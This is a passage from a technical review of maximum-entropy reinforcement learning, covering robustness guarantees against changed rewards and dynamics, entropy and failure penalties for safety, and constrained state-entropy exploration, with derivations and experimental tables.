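Another test shows why maximum-entropy training does more than add noise. An agent had to cross a flat area to a goal without entering penalized regions, where it lost 10 points per step. The maximum-entropy policy had low entropy near those regions at the start of the route and higher entropy in the second half, where mistakes did little harm. When the researchers added an L-shaped obstacle, this policy often found a way around, while a standard policy always collided with it. Adding random noise to the standard policy's actions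 got it past the obstacle but also led it into the penalized regions. This experiment is the closest of the group to a test of safety, as the others measure reward or success at the task.

In the peg-insertion task, an optimiser searched for the worst shift of the hole for each policy. Both kinds of agent succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy agent still inserted the peg, and beyond that neither did. This is the most direct test of the worst case, since most of the other changes were random or fixed in advance.

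Finally, they changed the body masses of simulated walking and running robots and compared SAC with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods that train the agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. Each result was an average over five training runs, with 30 episodes per run. With a large temperature, SAC did about as well as the other two methods or better, and it was much simpler to run. Part of its advantage could have come from a newer underlying algorithm, so the researchers gave the other methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, but PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for a one-legged hopper with a much heavier body.

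The temperature needed for these benefits depends on the task. Eysenbach and Levine used 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for pressing the button. Random actions along one route also cannot overcome every change. Ashlag and colleagues found that when a wall blocked a puck's usual path, adding a bonus for state entropy worked considerably better than policy entropy alone.

### An unusual set of changes

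These experiments do not confirm the theorem, because some of the changes lie outside its robust set. If a block prevents a movement that was possible before, P̃ is zero where P was not, so the size of the change is infinite. The agent still got around the blocks, which supports the simpler idea that an agent with several routes can reach its goal when one is blocked.

Small changes can also fall outside the set. Eysenbach and Levine give an example where the next state is a simple function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. If the adversary shifts the average next state without changing the amount of noise, the size of the change is again infinite. To stay within the set, the adversary must also make the dynamics noisier. A steady sideways wind would therefore be excluded, however gentle, while the same wind with gusts might be allowed.

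Even unchanged dynamics use some of the budget. If any of 100 next states can follow any of four actions, the unchanged dynamics use ln 400, or about 6 units, per step. The policy entropy is at most ln 4, or 1.39. So knowing that the budget is at least as large as the entropy doesn't show that the set includes the environment in which the agent trained.

Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of disturbances differs from the sets engineers normally use for robust control, and that maximum-entropy RL may not be robust to those standard sets. They also note that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute because its second term requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state. A designer can ignore that term only if the randomness is the same in every state.

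### Why no entropy bonus can be enough

A better choice of bonus would not close the gap. Ashlag and colleagues proved that no bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can reproduce the worst-case return over changed dynamics. Suppose that some such term, Ω(π, P), did so for every reward:

min over P̃ of E_P̃[r] = E_P[r] + Ω(π, P).

Now let the reward be the same constant for every state and action. The agent receives it wherever it goes, so changing the dynamics does not change the return. The two expected returns in the equation are then equal, so Ω(π, P) = 0. Since Ω does not depend on the reward, it must be zero for every reward.

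A robot that follows the same policy in two corridors with identical layouts has the same policy entropy and state entropy in both, even if one corridor runs beside a cliff and the other beside a soft mat. A slippery floor would do the robot far more harm beside the cliff, but only the reward reflects that difference.

The theorem rules out an exact match for all rewards, but it allows lower bounds like Eysenbach and Levine's, and an entropy bonus can still help in a particular task. A designer who wants the exact worst case over a chosen set of dynamics, however, needs a term that accounts for what the agent could lose.

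### A penalty that depends on the values

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) had already shown that a penalty on the policy alone corresponds to uncertain rewards, while uncertain dynamics require a penalty that also depends on the value function. An extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), adds learning algorithms and more experiments.

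The designer specifies how far the rewards and the transition probabilities in each state may move from their training values, measured as straight-line distances ρᵣ and ρ_P. The worst-case value of a policy then satisfies

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)] − ‖π(· | s)‖ (ρᵣ + γ ρ_P ‖V‖).

Here ‖π(· | s)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It equals 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.5 for one that chooses evenly among four actions, so the penalty is still smaller for more random policies. ‖V‖ is calculated the same way from the values of all states. When these values are larger, an error in the dynamics can reduce the return more, and the penalty is also larger.

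The penalty makes planning for the worst case much faster. The usual method solves a separate optimisation problem at each update. On a five-by-five grid, that method took 118.6 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the penalty and 0.01 seconds for planning without any robustness. The penalty and the slow method gave the same values when Derman and colleagues used them to evaluate a fixed policy.

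They trained neural networks on three simple physical tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and driving an underpowered car up a hill. After training, they changed properties such as gravity and mass. Training with the penalty generally performed about as well as the slow robust method, and both usually did better after these changes than standard training. When the mass of the pole changed, all three did about equally well. An update with the penalty took about 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 for the slow method and 0.25 for standard training.

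The theory covers only small changes to the dynamics. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 states, ρ_P can be at most about 0.001. The allowed changes also include some that could never occur, because the method doesn't require the altered transition probabilities to add up to one. The method therefore applies a penalty even when the reward is constant and no real change in the dynamics could do harm. Derman and colleagues note that a later method excludes these impossible changes, which makes the policies less cautious but requires more computation.

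### Staying close to a reference policy

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the uniform policy. Brekelmans and colleagues extend the reward result to any reference policy π₀. The agent pays α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The adversary's limit in each state becomes

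Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1,

and its worst choice is Δ(a) = α ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). It cuts the reward of actions that the agent has come to use more often than the reference policy does and raises the reward of those it uses less. For every reward in the robust set, the agent earns at least its original return minus the KL penalty.

Developers commonly use this penalty when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. The reference policy is the model before fine-tuning, and the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Those predictions can be wrong, and Brekelmans and colleagues say that protection against a mistaken reward is especially relevant to learning from human preferences.

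The penalty protects against larger errors for responses that the original model rarely gave. Suppose α = 0.1 and the original model gives a certain response once in a million times. If the adversary raises the reward of every other response by just 0.01, it can cut the reward of this one by about 1.15. Larger raises elsewhere would allow a larger cut, but never more than 1.38. If the predicted rating is too high by more than that, the guarantee does not cover the error. Halving α gives the model more freedom to pursue the reward but also halves the largest error the guarantee can cover.

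## How entropy and failure penalties keep an agent away from danger

Massiani and colleagues study whether the agent still meets its safety constraints, whereas the guarantees for changed rewards and dynamics concern the return. They argue that maximum-entropy RL steers an agent away from danger because fewer actions are safe there, so a safe agent can collect less entropy. A designer can use this effect with only a standard algorithm such as SAC and a large enough penalty for failure.

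### Fewer safe actions, less entropy

A policy that never fails can assign probability only to actions that lead to viable states. If a state has n such actions, the policy entropy there is at most ln n. On a grid with four possible moves, the entropy can reach ln 4 = 1.386 in the open, but only ln 3 = 1.099 beside a cliff, where three moves are safe. The agent therefore loses up to 0.288α of entropy bonus for each step it spends at the edge.

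This loss also changes what the agent does further from the edge. Suppose a long grid is two rows high, with a cliff below the lower row and a wall above the upper one. A move into the wall leaves the agent where it is, stepping off the cliff is forbidden, there are no rewards, and γ is 0.95. An agent that chose evenly among its safe moves would spend 43% of its time in the lower row. Under the more cautious policy given by the soft Bellman equation, the agent moves up from the lower row with probability 0.44 instead of 0.33, and down from the upper row with probability 0.18 instead of 0.25. This reduces its time beside the cliff to 29%. In the upper row, it accepts slightly less entropy per step (1.371 instead of 1.386) because staying there lets it collect more later.

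The agent still visits the lower row. If it never moved down, it would have only three moves in the upper row too, and would lose entropy there. Massiani and colleagues expect the same compromise in general, with the policy making moves towards danger less likely without ruling them out. By contrast, an agent that followed the mode of the policy in this example would move up from the lower row and never come back down.

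### Measuring the options that remain

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the viability kernel, the set of all viable states, with a spaceship at one of four heights above the ground. The ship can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths, and gravity is stronger lower down. The top three heights are viable. At the lowest, the ship has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. At the third height from the top, exactly one action avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to the top two. Heim and colleagues measure a state's safety by its number of viable actions, which is 1 at the third height.

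This count can mislead when it is added up along a path. Suppose a state gains an extra action that leads somewhere viable but with few options left. Its count goes up, although the new action only makes it easier to end up in a tight spot. Massiani and colleagues therefore use the entropy of the policy itself, added up over time:

S(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ)) ].

An extra action adds to a policy's cumulative entropy only if the policy sometimes takes it, and the total then also includes the low entropy of the state it leads to. One safe policy counts as more robust than another if its cumulative entropy is at least as high from every viable state. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked, because each has higher cumulative entropy from different states.

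A higher temperature always gives a policy that is at least as robust in this sense. Let β be a higher temperature than α, and write R and S for the return and cumulative entropy of the best safe policy at each. Since each policy is the best at its own temperature,

R_α + αS_α ≥ R_β + αS_β,

R_β + βS_β ≥ R_α + βS_α.

Adding the two lines gives (β − α)(S_β − S_α) ≥ 0, so S_β ≥ S_α. As the temperature grows without limit, the policy approaches the one that collects the most entropy while staying safe.

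The proof is about entropy and does not show that the policy withstands more noise. Massiani and colleagues connect the two informally, arguing that a random disturbance has fewer chances to cause an unsafe action when the policy stays where most actions are safe. They rely on experiments to support this and leave a precise version to future work. They also recommend running the mode of the policy after training, but the mode is deterministic and therefore has zero entropy, so entropy cannot be used to rank one mode above another.

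### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

So far, the unsafe actions have been forbidden. An agent that learns by trial and error does not know which actions are unsafe, but it can learn from a penalty p for each failure.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that, without an entropy bonus, every policy that is optimal under a large enough finite penalty is safe and has the highest return of any safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. Their proof assumes that once the agent has left the viability kernel, it fails within some maximum number of steps, T. Since the agent discounts a penalty T steps away, the formula for a sufficient penalty contains the factor 1/γᵀ. With γ = 0.95, this factor is 1.7 for T = 10 and 169 for T = 100. An agent that discounts heavily may therefore need a very large penalty if failures develop slowly.

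The result holds only when the designer allows no failures at all. *Safe Value Functions* gives a counterexample in which the designer permits a small risk of failure. At the correct penalty, the safe and unsafe actions are equally good, so an optimal agent might take the unsafe one every time.

With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty gives a perfectly safe policy, because every action keeps some probability. Massiani and colleagues therefore aim for something weaker. A policy is δ-safe if, in every viable state, it gives a probability of at most δ to each action that leaves the viability kernel. The agent now maximises

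return + α × cumulative entropy − p × discounted failures.

Their main theorem is that for any temperature above zero and any positive δ and ε, however small, there is a penalty threshold above which the best policy is always δ-safe and its probabilities for the viable actions differ by less than ε from those of the best policy under the hard rule. A designer can therefore bring the agent as close as they like to the constrained solution by making the penalty large enough.

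Because δ applies at every step, even a small value can leave a sizeable risk. For example, a policy that takes an unsafe action with probability 0.001 per step has an 18% chance of taking at least one within 200 steps.

The mode can be perfectly safe at a finite penalty. With four actions, the most probable one has a probability of at least 0.25. If every unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, the most probable action must be safe, so the mode never leaves the viability kernel. Meeting this condition is far easier than making the sampled policy reliable.

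The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and dynamics in which an action always has the same result. Strong enough noise would undermine the definitions themselves. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows disturbances of unlimited size, so it defines viability only over a limited number of steps.

### Temperature against penalty

Dividing the agent's objective by α does not change which policy is best, and leaves

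return/α + cumulative entropy − (p/α) × discounted failures.

If the designer raises α and keeps p fixed, the penalty shrinks relative to the entropy and eventually stops affecting the agent's behavior. On a grid where all four moves are possible, the agent then chooses each with equal probability, even at the edge of a cliff.

Suppose the agent is beside the cliff, where three safe moves are equally good and the fourth, stepping off, is worth 20 less after the penalty. The probability that the agent steps off is below one in a billion at α = 1, 0.2% at α = 4, and 2.7% at α = 8.

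The proof of the theorem gives a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough, A + α(B + C ln(1/δ)), where A, B and C depend on the task. Doubling the temperature α may therefore almost double the penalty needed. The penalty grows more slowly as δ shrinks, since each tenfold reduction in δ adds a fixed amount for a given α. Massiani and colleagues warn that, in practice, a very large penalty can make neural network training unstable.

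### The cliff grid

Massiani and colleagues first tried this on a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to compute the best policy directly. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the three middle squares of the bottom row are the cliff, and the right-hand column is the target. Each step outside the cliff and the target gives a reward of −1, and γ is 0.95.

In one version, a fence removes the moves that lead into the cliff. The shortest route runs along the row just above the cliff and passes through three squares that each allow only three moves. A route one row higher avoids these squares but is one step longer. It gains up to 3 × 0.288α in entropy and loses 1 point of reward, which suggests that the agent switches routes at a temperature α of around 1.2. This estimate is crude because it ignores discounting and an agent acting at random doesn't keep to a single route. In the computed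 policies, the agent's most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target as α rose from 1 to 4 to 8, as expected.

An agent that starts on the left and maximizes only entropy heads for the top left corner instead of the target. At the target it could use all four moves forever, but getting there would take it closer to the cliff, and the discount factor γ gives less weight to what comes later. Too high a temperature can therefore stop the agent from doing its task at all.

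The other version has no fence, and the researchers tried penalties of 10, 15 and 100. With a large enough penalty, the agent behaved as it did in the fenced grid. The smallest penalty that kept the mode safe was roughly 10 to 16 for temperatures up to about 30, and higher temperatures required larger penalties. Raising the penalty made the agent less likely to step off, while raising the temperature made it more likely to.

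This grid is a hard test for the penalty because the agent keeps collecting entropy bonuses after it falls. It can never leave the cliff, but all four moves remain available there, so it can collect up to 27.7α in total. It also stops losing 1 unit of reward per step, so without the penalty, the cliff would be as good as the target.

If failure ends the episode, the agent also loses all later bonuses, and this loss grows with α. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that avoid "death" states for this reason alone, since they seek only variety in their actions and states, and death ends that variety. The effect is less dependable for robots with continuous actions. The entropy of a narrow bell curve is negative, so an agent that must act precisely to stay safe can receive negative bonuses and may end the episode to avoid them.

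### SARSA and the older cliff result

Reinforcement learning researchers knew long before this work that randomness during learning can make an agent cautious. Cliff walking, a standard teaching example, shows this. In the usual version, each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. Two classical algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, learn different routes. Q-learning values each action as if the agent will always choose the best action afterwards, so it learns the shortest route, along the edge, and the agent's random moves sometimes take it off the cliff. SARSA values each action by what the agent actually does next, including random moves. At the edge, each step has a 0.025 probability of a random move off the cliff, an expected loss of 2.5, so SARSA learns a longer route further from the edge and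 earns more reward during training.

In SARSA, the caution comes from random moves that the agent cannot suppress. If the designer gradually reduces them to zero, SARSA also learns the route along the edge. A maximum-entropy agent can make a dangerous move arbitrarily unlikely, but doing so reduces its entropy, and that loss is part of each state's value. The route therefore stays cautious even when the agent always takes its most likely action.

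Fox, Pakman and Tishby found the same effect earlier in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015). Their algorithm, G-learning, penalizes the agent for departing from a uniformly random policy. The penalty for ruling out one of four moves is ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.288, the same amount that a maximum-entropy agent loses beside the cliff. In their version of the task, where the penalty for a fall was only 5, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions. But G-learning reduces the penalty for departing from the random policy as experience accumulates, so its values approach those of Q-learning and the agent becomes less cautious.

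Lowering the temperature to zero during training should have the same effect. Massiani and colleagues advise against this common practice when robustness matters. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues did find some robustness after the temperature had reached zero, but it came from the path the training took. The objective at α = 0 doesn't reward an agent for keeping its distance from danger.

### A pendulum and a hopper under noise

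The remaining experiments used SAC on two simulated machines with continuous states and actions, which the theorem does not cover. Massiani and colleagues trained 25 policies at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, keeping the temperature fixed during each run and adding no noise. They then ran the mode of each policy for 100 episodes, adding a random disturbance between −ε and ε to every action, and counted the episodes without a failure.

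The pendulum starts upright and fails if it tilts more than 90 degrees, which incurs a penalty of 90. The reward is highest at a tilt of 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, so that angle lies outside the viability kernel. The agent has to lean the pendulum towards the target and stop in time. At higher temperatures, the pendulum settled closer to upright, where the agent had more room for error but earned less reward.

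The hopper is a one-legged robot with three motors. It gets a reward for moving forward and for staying upright, and a penalty of 500 when it fails to stay upright (300 in the paper's list of settings). In both tasks, a failure ends the episode.

The table gives the average share of episodes without failure. The pendulum's motor commands range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

| Temperature α | Pendulum, ε = 1.0 | Pendulum, ε = 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.5 | Hopper, ε = 0.8 |
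|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 92% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

The evidence is strong for the pendulum. Without noise, no policy failed at any temperature, so testing in the training conditions would not have shown that α = 0.4 was safer than α = 0.1. With disturbances of up to half the motor's range, policies with α = 0.1 failed in most episodes, while those with α = 0.4 never failed. Raising the temperature stopped helping near the top of the tested values, and α = 1.0 did slightly worse than 0.8 under strong noise.

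The hopper's results also improved with temperature, but less steadily. At α = 1.0, the hopper failed in 11% of episodes even without noise, compared with almost none at 0.8. Results varied widely between training runs. At α = 0.8 and ε = 0.8, the average success rate was 58% with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so some policies must have nearly always stayed up while others nearly always fell.

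Part of this variation arises because the hopper learned different behaviours at high temperatures. In some training runs it learned to hop slowly and carefully, and in others it learned to stand still and collect the reward for being upright. Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour, and it counts as a success because the test checks only for failures. They do not report separate success rates for the two behaviours, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from robots that stood still.

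## Covering more states, with and without a safety budget

An agent can collect a lot of policy entropy while following a single route. Suppose a fork leads to two corridors of ten squares each, and every square offers two equally good movements that both lead to the next square. An agent that always turns left but chooses its movements at random collects ln 2 ten times per trip, or 6.9 in total. An agent that tosses a coin at the fork and then always uses the same movement collects ln 2 only once. But the second agent has higher state entropy, because it spreads its time over twenty squares (ln 20 = 3.00) rather than ten (ln 10 = 2.30). If something blocks the left corridor, only the second agent can still get through.

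### Rewarding an agent for coverage

State entropy is −Σ d(s) ln d(s), where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a goal for agents that have no reward yet. State entropy is harder to maximise than policy entropy because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the policy already visits it. The total is therefore not a sum of separate rewards, so the Bellman equations do not apply directly.

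Averaging the action probabilities of two good policies can also produce a worse one. In an example from the same paper, an agent makes two moves and finishes in one of three places. Two different policies can each reach the three places equally often, while their average reaches them, for example, 37.5%, 25% and 37.5% of the time. The agent avoids this problem if it picks one of the two policies before each episode and follows it throughout.

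The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues builds such a mixture. In each round, it estimates how often the current mixture visits each state and sets a reward that is higher in rarely visited states. It then trains a new policy on that reward with a standard method and adds the policy to the mixture with a small weight. If the estimates and the training are accurate enough, the mixture's state entropy gets as close to the maximum as the designer likes, although the number of rounds that guarantees this grows with the number of states.

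Counting visits becomes impractical when there are many states. To test the algorithm on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 29 state variables, the researchers compressed the state to seven numbers and divided their ranges into bins, which still gave about 194 million cells. Each estimate used 100,000 steps, so nearly all the cells must have been empty.

Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, measure distances instead. They take N visited states and find the distance Rᵢ from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is short where visits are crowded together. The density of visits around a state is roughly k/N divided by the volume of a ball of radius Rᵢ. Averaging the negative logarithm of this density gives

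state entropy ≈ constant + (p/N) Σᵢ ln Rᵢ,

where p is the number of state variables. Doubling every distance in a two-dimensional space adds 2 ln 2, or 1.39.

*State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) turns the estimate into a bonus for each state, ln(Rᵢ + 1), which a designer can add to the reward in any standard algorithm. For complex observations such as camera images, the method measures distances between the outputs of a neural network with fixed random weights. Because the weights never change, the distance between two images stays the same throughout training.

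### An adversary that knows the agent's routes

Ashlag and colleagues extended the duality between entropy and changed rewards to state entropy. Let Δ(s) be the average cut in reward in state s and S the number of states. If the adversary must satisfy

α ln [ (1/S) Σₛ exp(Δ(s)/α) ] ≤ ε,

then

worst-case return = E[r] − ε + α(H(d) − ln S),

where H(d) is the state entropy. The formula has the same form as the one for policy entropy, but the adversary uses different information. Against policy entropy, it considers each state separately and cuts the rewards of the actions the agent prefers there. Against state entropy, it considers the whole pattern of visits and makes the largest cuts in the busiest states.

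In the two corridors, with α = 1 and ε = 0, the adversary can cut every reward on the left by almost ln 2 = 0.69 if it raises the rewards on the right enough. An agent that always turns left loses that full amount, while one that uses both corridors equally loses nothing, because the adversary must offset any cut on one side with at least as large a total rise elsewhere.

The temperature α determines how much the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few states. As α approaches zero, the adversary cannot cut any state's reward by more than ε. As α grows without limit, only the average cut has to stay within ε, so with 64 states and ε = 0.01, the adversary could cut one state's reward by 0.64 without raising any other.

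For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound:

worst-case return ≥ exp( E[ln r] + α(H(d) − ln S) − ε ).

The budget now limits how much the new dynamics alter the agent's visits. Unchanged dynamics use none of it, so the robust set always includes the training environment. The policy-entropy bound of Eysenbach and Levine does not guarantee this. Adding policy entropy at the same temperature gives a weaker bound over the same set.

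This bound also has little to do with the practical tests. As with the policy-entropy bound, a wall across the agent's usual path counts as an infinite change. In a task where the reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal, E[ln r] is minus infinity, so the theorem guarantees only that the return is at least zero.

### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

The first experiments used MiniGrid, a simple grid simulator. The agent starts in the top left corner of an empty eight-by-eight grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. It can step forward, turn left or turn right. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents with no entropy bonus, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy to keep training stable. For each bonus they chose the largest weight that reduced performance in the empty grid by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents of each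 kind from different random seeds and tested each for 200 episodes.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six squares long in a random column | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven blocked squares at random | Both bonuses help; policy entropy slightly better |
| Goal in a random square | Policy entropy helps; state entropy helps more |

These results fit the difference between the two bonuses. An agent with random actions will often take the step aside needed to avoid a small obstacle on its usual route, but a long wall requires a different route. An agent that rarely leaves its usual route is also unlikely to find a goal that has moved. The advantage of state entropy was largest when the new goal was far from the old one.

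The second task, Pusher, was Eysenbach and Levine's puck-pushing task, with the same row of three blocks across the usual path. It used the same numbers of seeds and test episodes, and an attempt succeeded if the puck finished within 0.1 of the goal. State entropy again did much better than policy entropy. The success rate with the blocks in place rose as the temperature increased, then levelled off.

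The state-entropy agents also had a policy-entropy bonus, so the researchers trained one of the learned policies for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but it still got around the blocks about as often. This is good evidence that the agents got around the blocks because they had learned a variety of routes, not because each action was random.

In Pusher, the designers helped the agent by measuring state entropy only over the position of the puck, which was exactly what the blocks obstructed. A designer who does not know what will change may choose less useful variables. All of these tests measured task success and did not penalize hitting a wall.

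### Too few episodes

An agent has to estimate its state entropy from a limited number of episodes, and if there are too few, the bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, suppose a grid has two rows and six columns, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the top row. One policy tosses a coin to choose between the top row, which takes it through six squares, and a route along the bottom row, which takes it through eight. Another policy always zigzags through all twelve.

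If the algorithm scores one episode at a time, the coin-tossing policy averages (ln 6 + ln 8)/2 = 1.94 and the zigzag gets ln 12 = 2.48. This score leaves out how the coin-tossing policy's route varies between episodes. Measured over many episodes together, that policy has an entropy of 2.44, almost as high as the zigzag's, and it reaches the goal sooner. The zigzag is also fragile, because an obstacle anywhere on its route blocks it. Ashlag and colleagues use a grid of this size to show that a bonus based on one episode favours the longest deterministic route.

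State entropy is also harder to estimate when there are many state variables. The error in the nearest-neighbour estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of episodes and D the number of state variables. For the return or the policy entropy, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). With six state variables, halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many episodes for state entropy, compared with four times as many for the return.

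To test this in Pusher, the researchers kept 32 episodes in each training batch but calculated the bonus from smaller groups. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy when the blocks were present. Performance without the blocks hardly changed, so a designer who tested only in the training environment would not notice the problem.

### Exploring within a budget

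A state-entropy bonus rewards a first visit to a hazard as much as a first visit to any other state. Mutti and colleagues exclude dangerous states by assuming that the agent can always return to every state, whatever policy it follows. This assumption fails for a robot that can break itself.

*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) adds a cost budget instead. Its algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization, uses no reward. It looks for the policy with the highest state entropy among those whose expected total cost over T steps is at most d. The costs are undiscounted because many real limits are too. For example, the charge an electric car uses later drains its battery as much as the charge it uses now. Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

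1. The agent runs its current policy for several episodes and records the states, actions and costs.
2. The algorithm adds a multiple of (average cost − d) to the Lagrange multiplier λ, but never lets λ fall below zero. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15.
3. It changes the policy to raise the nearest-neighbour estimate of state entropy and lower λ times the cost. To judge a new policy from the old policy's data, it gives more weight to states that the new policy would visit more often. These weights become unreliable as the policies diverge, so it stops once the pattern of visits has changed by a set amount.
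4. It discards the data and starts again.

The third step uses discounted costs because estimates of the undiscounted total vary too much from batch to batch. Yang and Spaan show that discounting leads to the same solution if the discounted and undiscounted costs always rise together. This is approximately true when episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

They tested CEM on five simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and counted a cost of 1 for every unsafe step. In the simplest task, an agent moved around a central hazard. The hardest had 56 state variables and involved a car driving among fixed and moving obstacles. The algorithm of Mutti and colleagues, which has no budget, explored widely but also entered the unsafe areas. Two versions of SAC with a cost multiplier, one of them with a nearest-neighbour bonus, stayed within the budget but explored little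 in three of the tasks. Only CEM combined wide coverage with an acceptable cost at the end of training. It does not limit the cost at the start, because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

### A penalty method with a global guarantee

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, describe CEM as heuristic and propose a method with a stronger guarantee. They maximise the entropy of state-action pairs, which equals the state entropy plus the average policy entropy. In place of an adjustable multiplier, they subtract a fixed weight κ times the square of the excess cost:

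entropy − κ × [cost − budget]₊².

The bracket is zero when the policy is within budget. Each update estimates how often the agent visits every state-action pair and computes a temporary reward that is high for rare pairs and low for high-cost ones. A standard policy-gradient step then improves the policy on that reward. The weight on cost is 2κ times the current excess, so it adjusts automatically but falls to zero when the excess does. If holding the agent to its budget requires a weight of 10, then κ = 50 leaves an excess of about 0.1, and κ = 500 leaves about 0.01.

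Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy's entropy comes within any chosen ε of the best possible, with an expected excess cost of at most ε. The previous guarantee for this kind of method covered only the average over all rounds of training, so excess caution in one round could offset a violation in another. The proof requires a number of episodes proportional to ε⁻⁶, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many.

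The proof that CEM brings λ close to its best value assumes that every update finds a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and that costs depend only on the state. Wolf and colleagues prove that their own updates find a nearly optimal policy, but only when there are finitely many states and actions and the policy's parameters correspond closely to patterns of visits. They verify this last condition for policies stored in a table when the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Yang and Spaan are mainly interested in agents that start from only a few states, since exploration is harder in that case.

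Wolf and colleagues compared their method on two tasks with a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier as CEM does. The first task was a grid with four holes, where entering a hole has a cost of 50 and entering any other square has a cost of −0.001. With a budget of zero, the agent can be in a hole for at most about one step in 50,000. In the second task, the agent had to explore the movements of a pole on a cart without driving the cart too far to either side. The table gives the share of policies late in training that exceeded the budget by no more than a set amount.

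| Task | Permitted excess | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid | 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Pole on cart | 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Pole on cart | 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |

The primal-dual method's cost kept swinging above and below the limit, so its safety depended on when training stopped. Late in training, 86% of the penalty method's policies kept the pole swinging up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% for the primal-dual method, so standing still does not explain the penalty method's lower cost. The cart task has continuous states, which the theorem does not cover. On the grid, raising κ from 1 to 100 doubled the training time but hardly changed the final policy, so a designer can safely choose a high value.

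These figures do not show that the penalty method is safer than CEM, because the tasks and budgets were different and the comparison was with another multiplier method. Neither algorithm keeps the agent within budget while it is still learning to explore.

### A guide for a new learner

One solution is to let the violations happen in a simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), an agent called the guide first learns to move around the simulator within a safety budget, without any reward. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task under the guide's supervision. The same guide can supervise many students because its training doesn't depend on their tasks.

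The guide learned using SAC with a cost multiplier and received a reward for the distance it moved at each step. This reward is simpler than a state-entropy bonus. A guide trained with policy entropy alone was also safe, but it covered less ground, and its students needed more experience to perform well.

The guide helps the student in two ways. First, the student's reward includes λ ln π_guide(a | s), which favours actions the guide would probably take. λ is the multiplier on the student's own cost, so the student imitates the guide closely while the student is unsafe and more loosely as it improves. Second, the student controls the robot at the start of each episode, but after the first unsafe step the guide takes over until the end. This works for a budget that permits a few unsafe steps, but the guide would take over too late if the first one destroyed the robot.

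Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task if the available actions are the same, the real budget is no stricter, and the guide can observe everything that affects future costs. The theorem covers only the guide, and the evidence that the student and guide are safe together comes from experiments.

Those experiments used three simulated navigation tasks with hazards, each with ten seeds. The guided student stayed within its budget throughout training. The only other method to do so used an expert that already knew the target task. Agents that learned from scratch exceeded the budget early on, as did agents that adapted a pre-trained safe policy to the new reward. Gradually reducing the guide's share of control, instead of calling on it after an unsafe step, failed to keep the agent safe in the two harder tasks. These results exclude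 violations during the guide's own training.

Yang and Spaan later used the same framework to compare guides on two tasks. A guide that explored without a budget helped the student earn high rewards quickly, but left it hardly safer than a student learning from scratch. A very cautious guide kept the student safe, but the student earned less than it would have without help. With a guide trained by CEM, the student learned quickly and stayed within its budget.

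## Tasks in which maximising entropy causes failure

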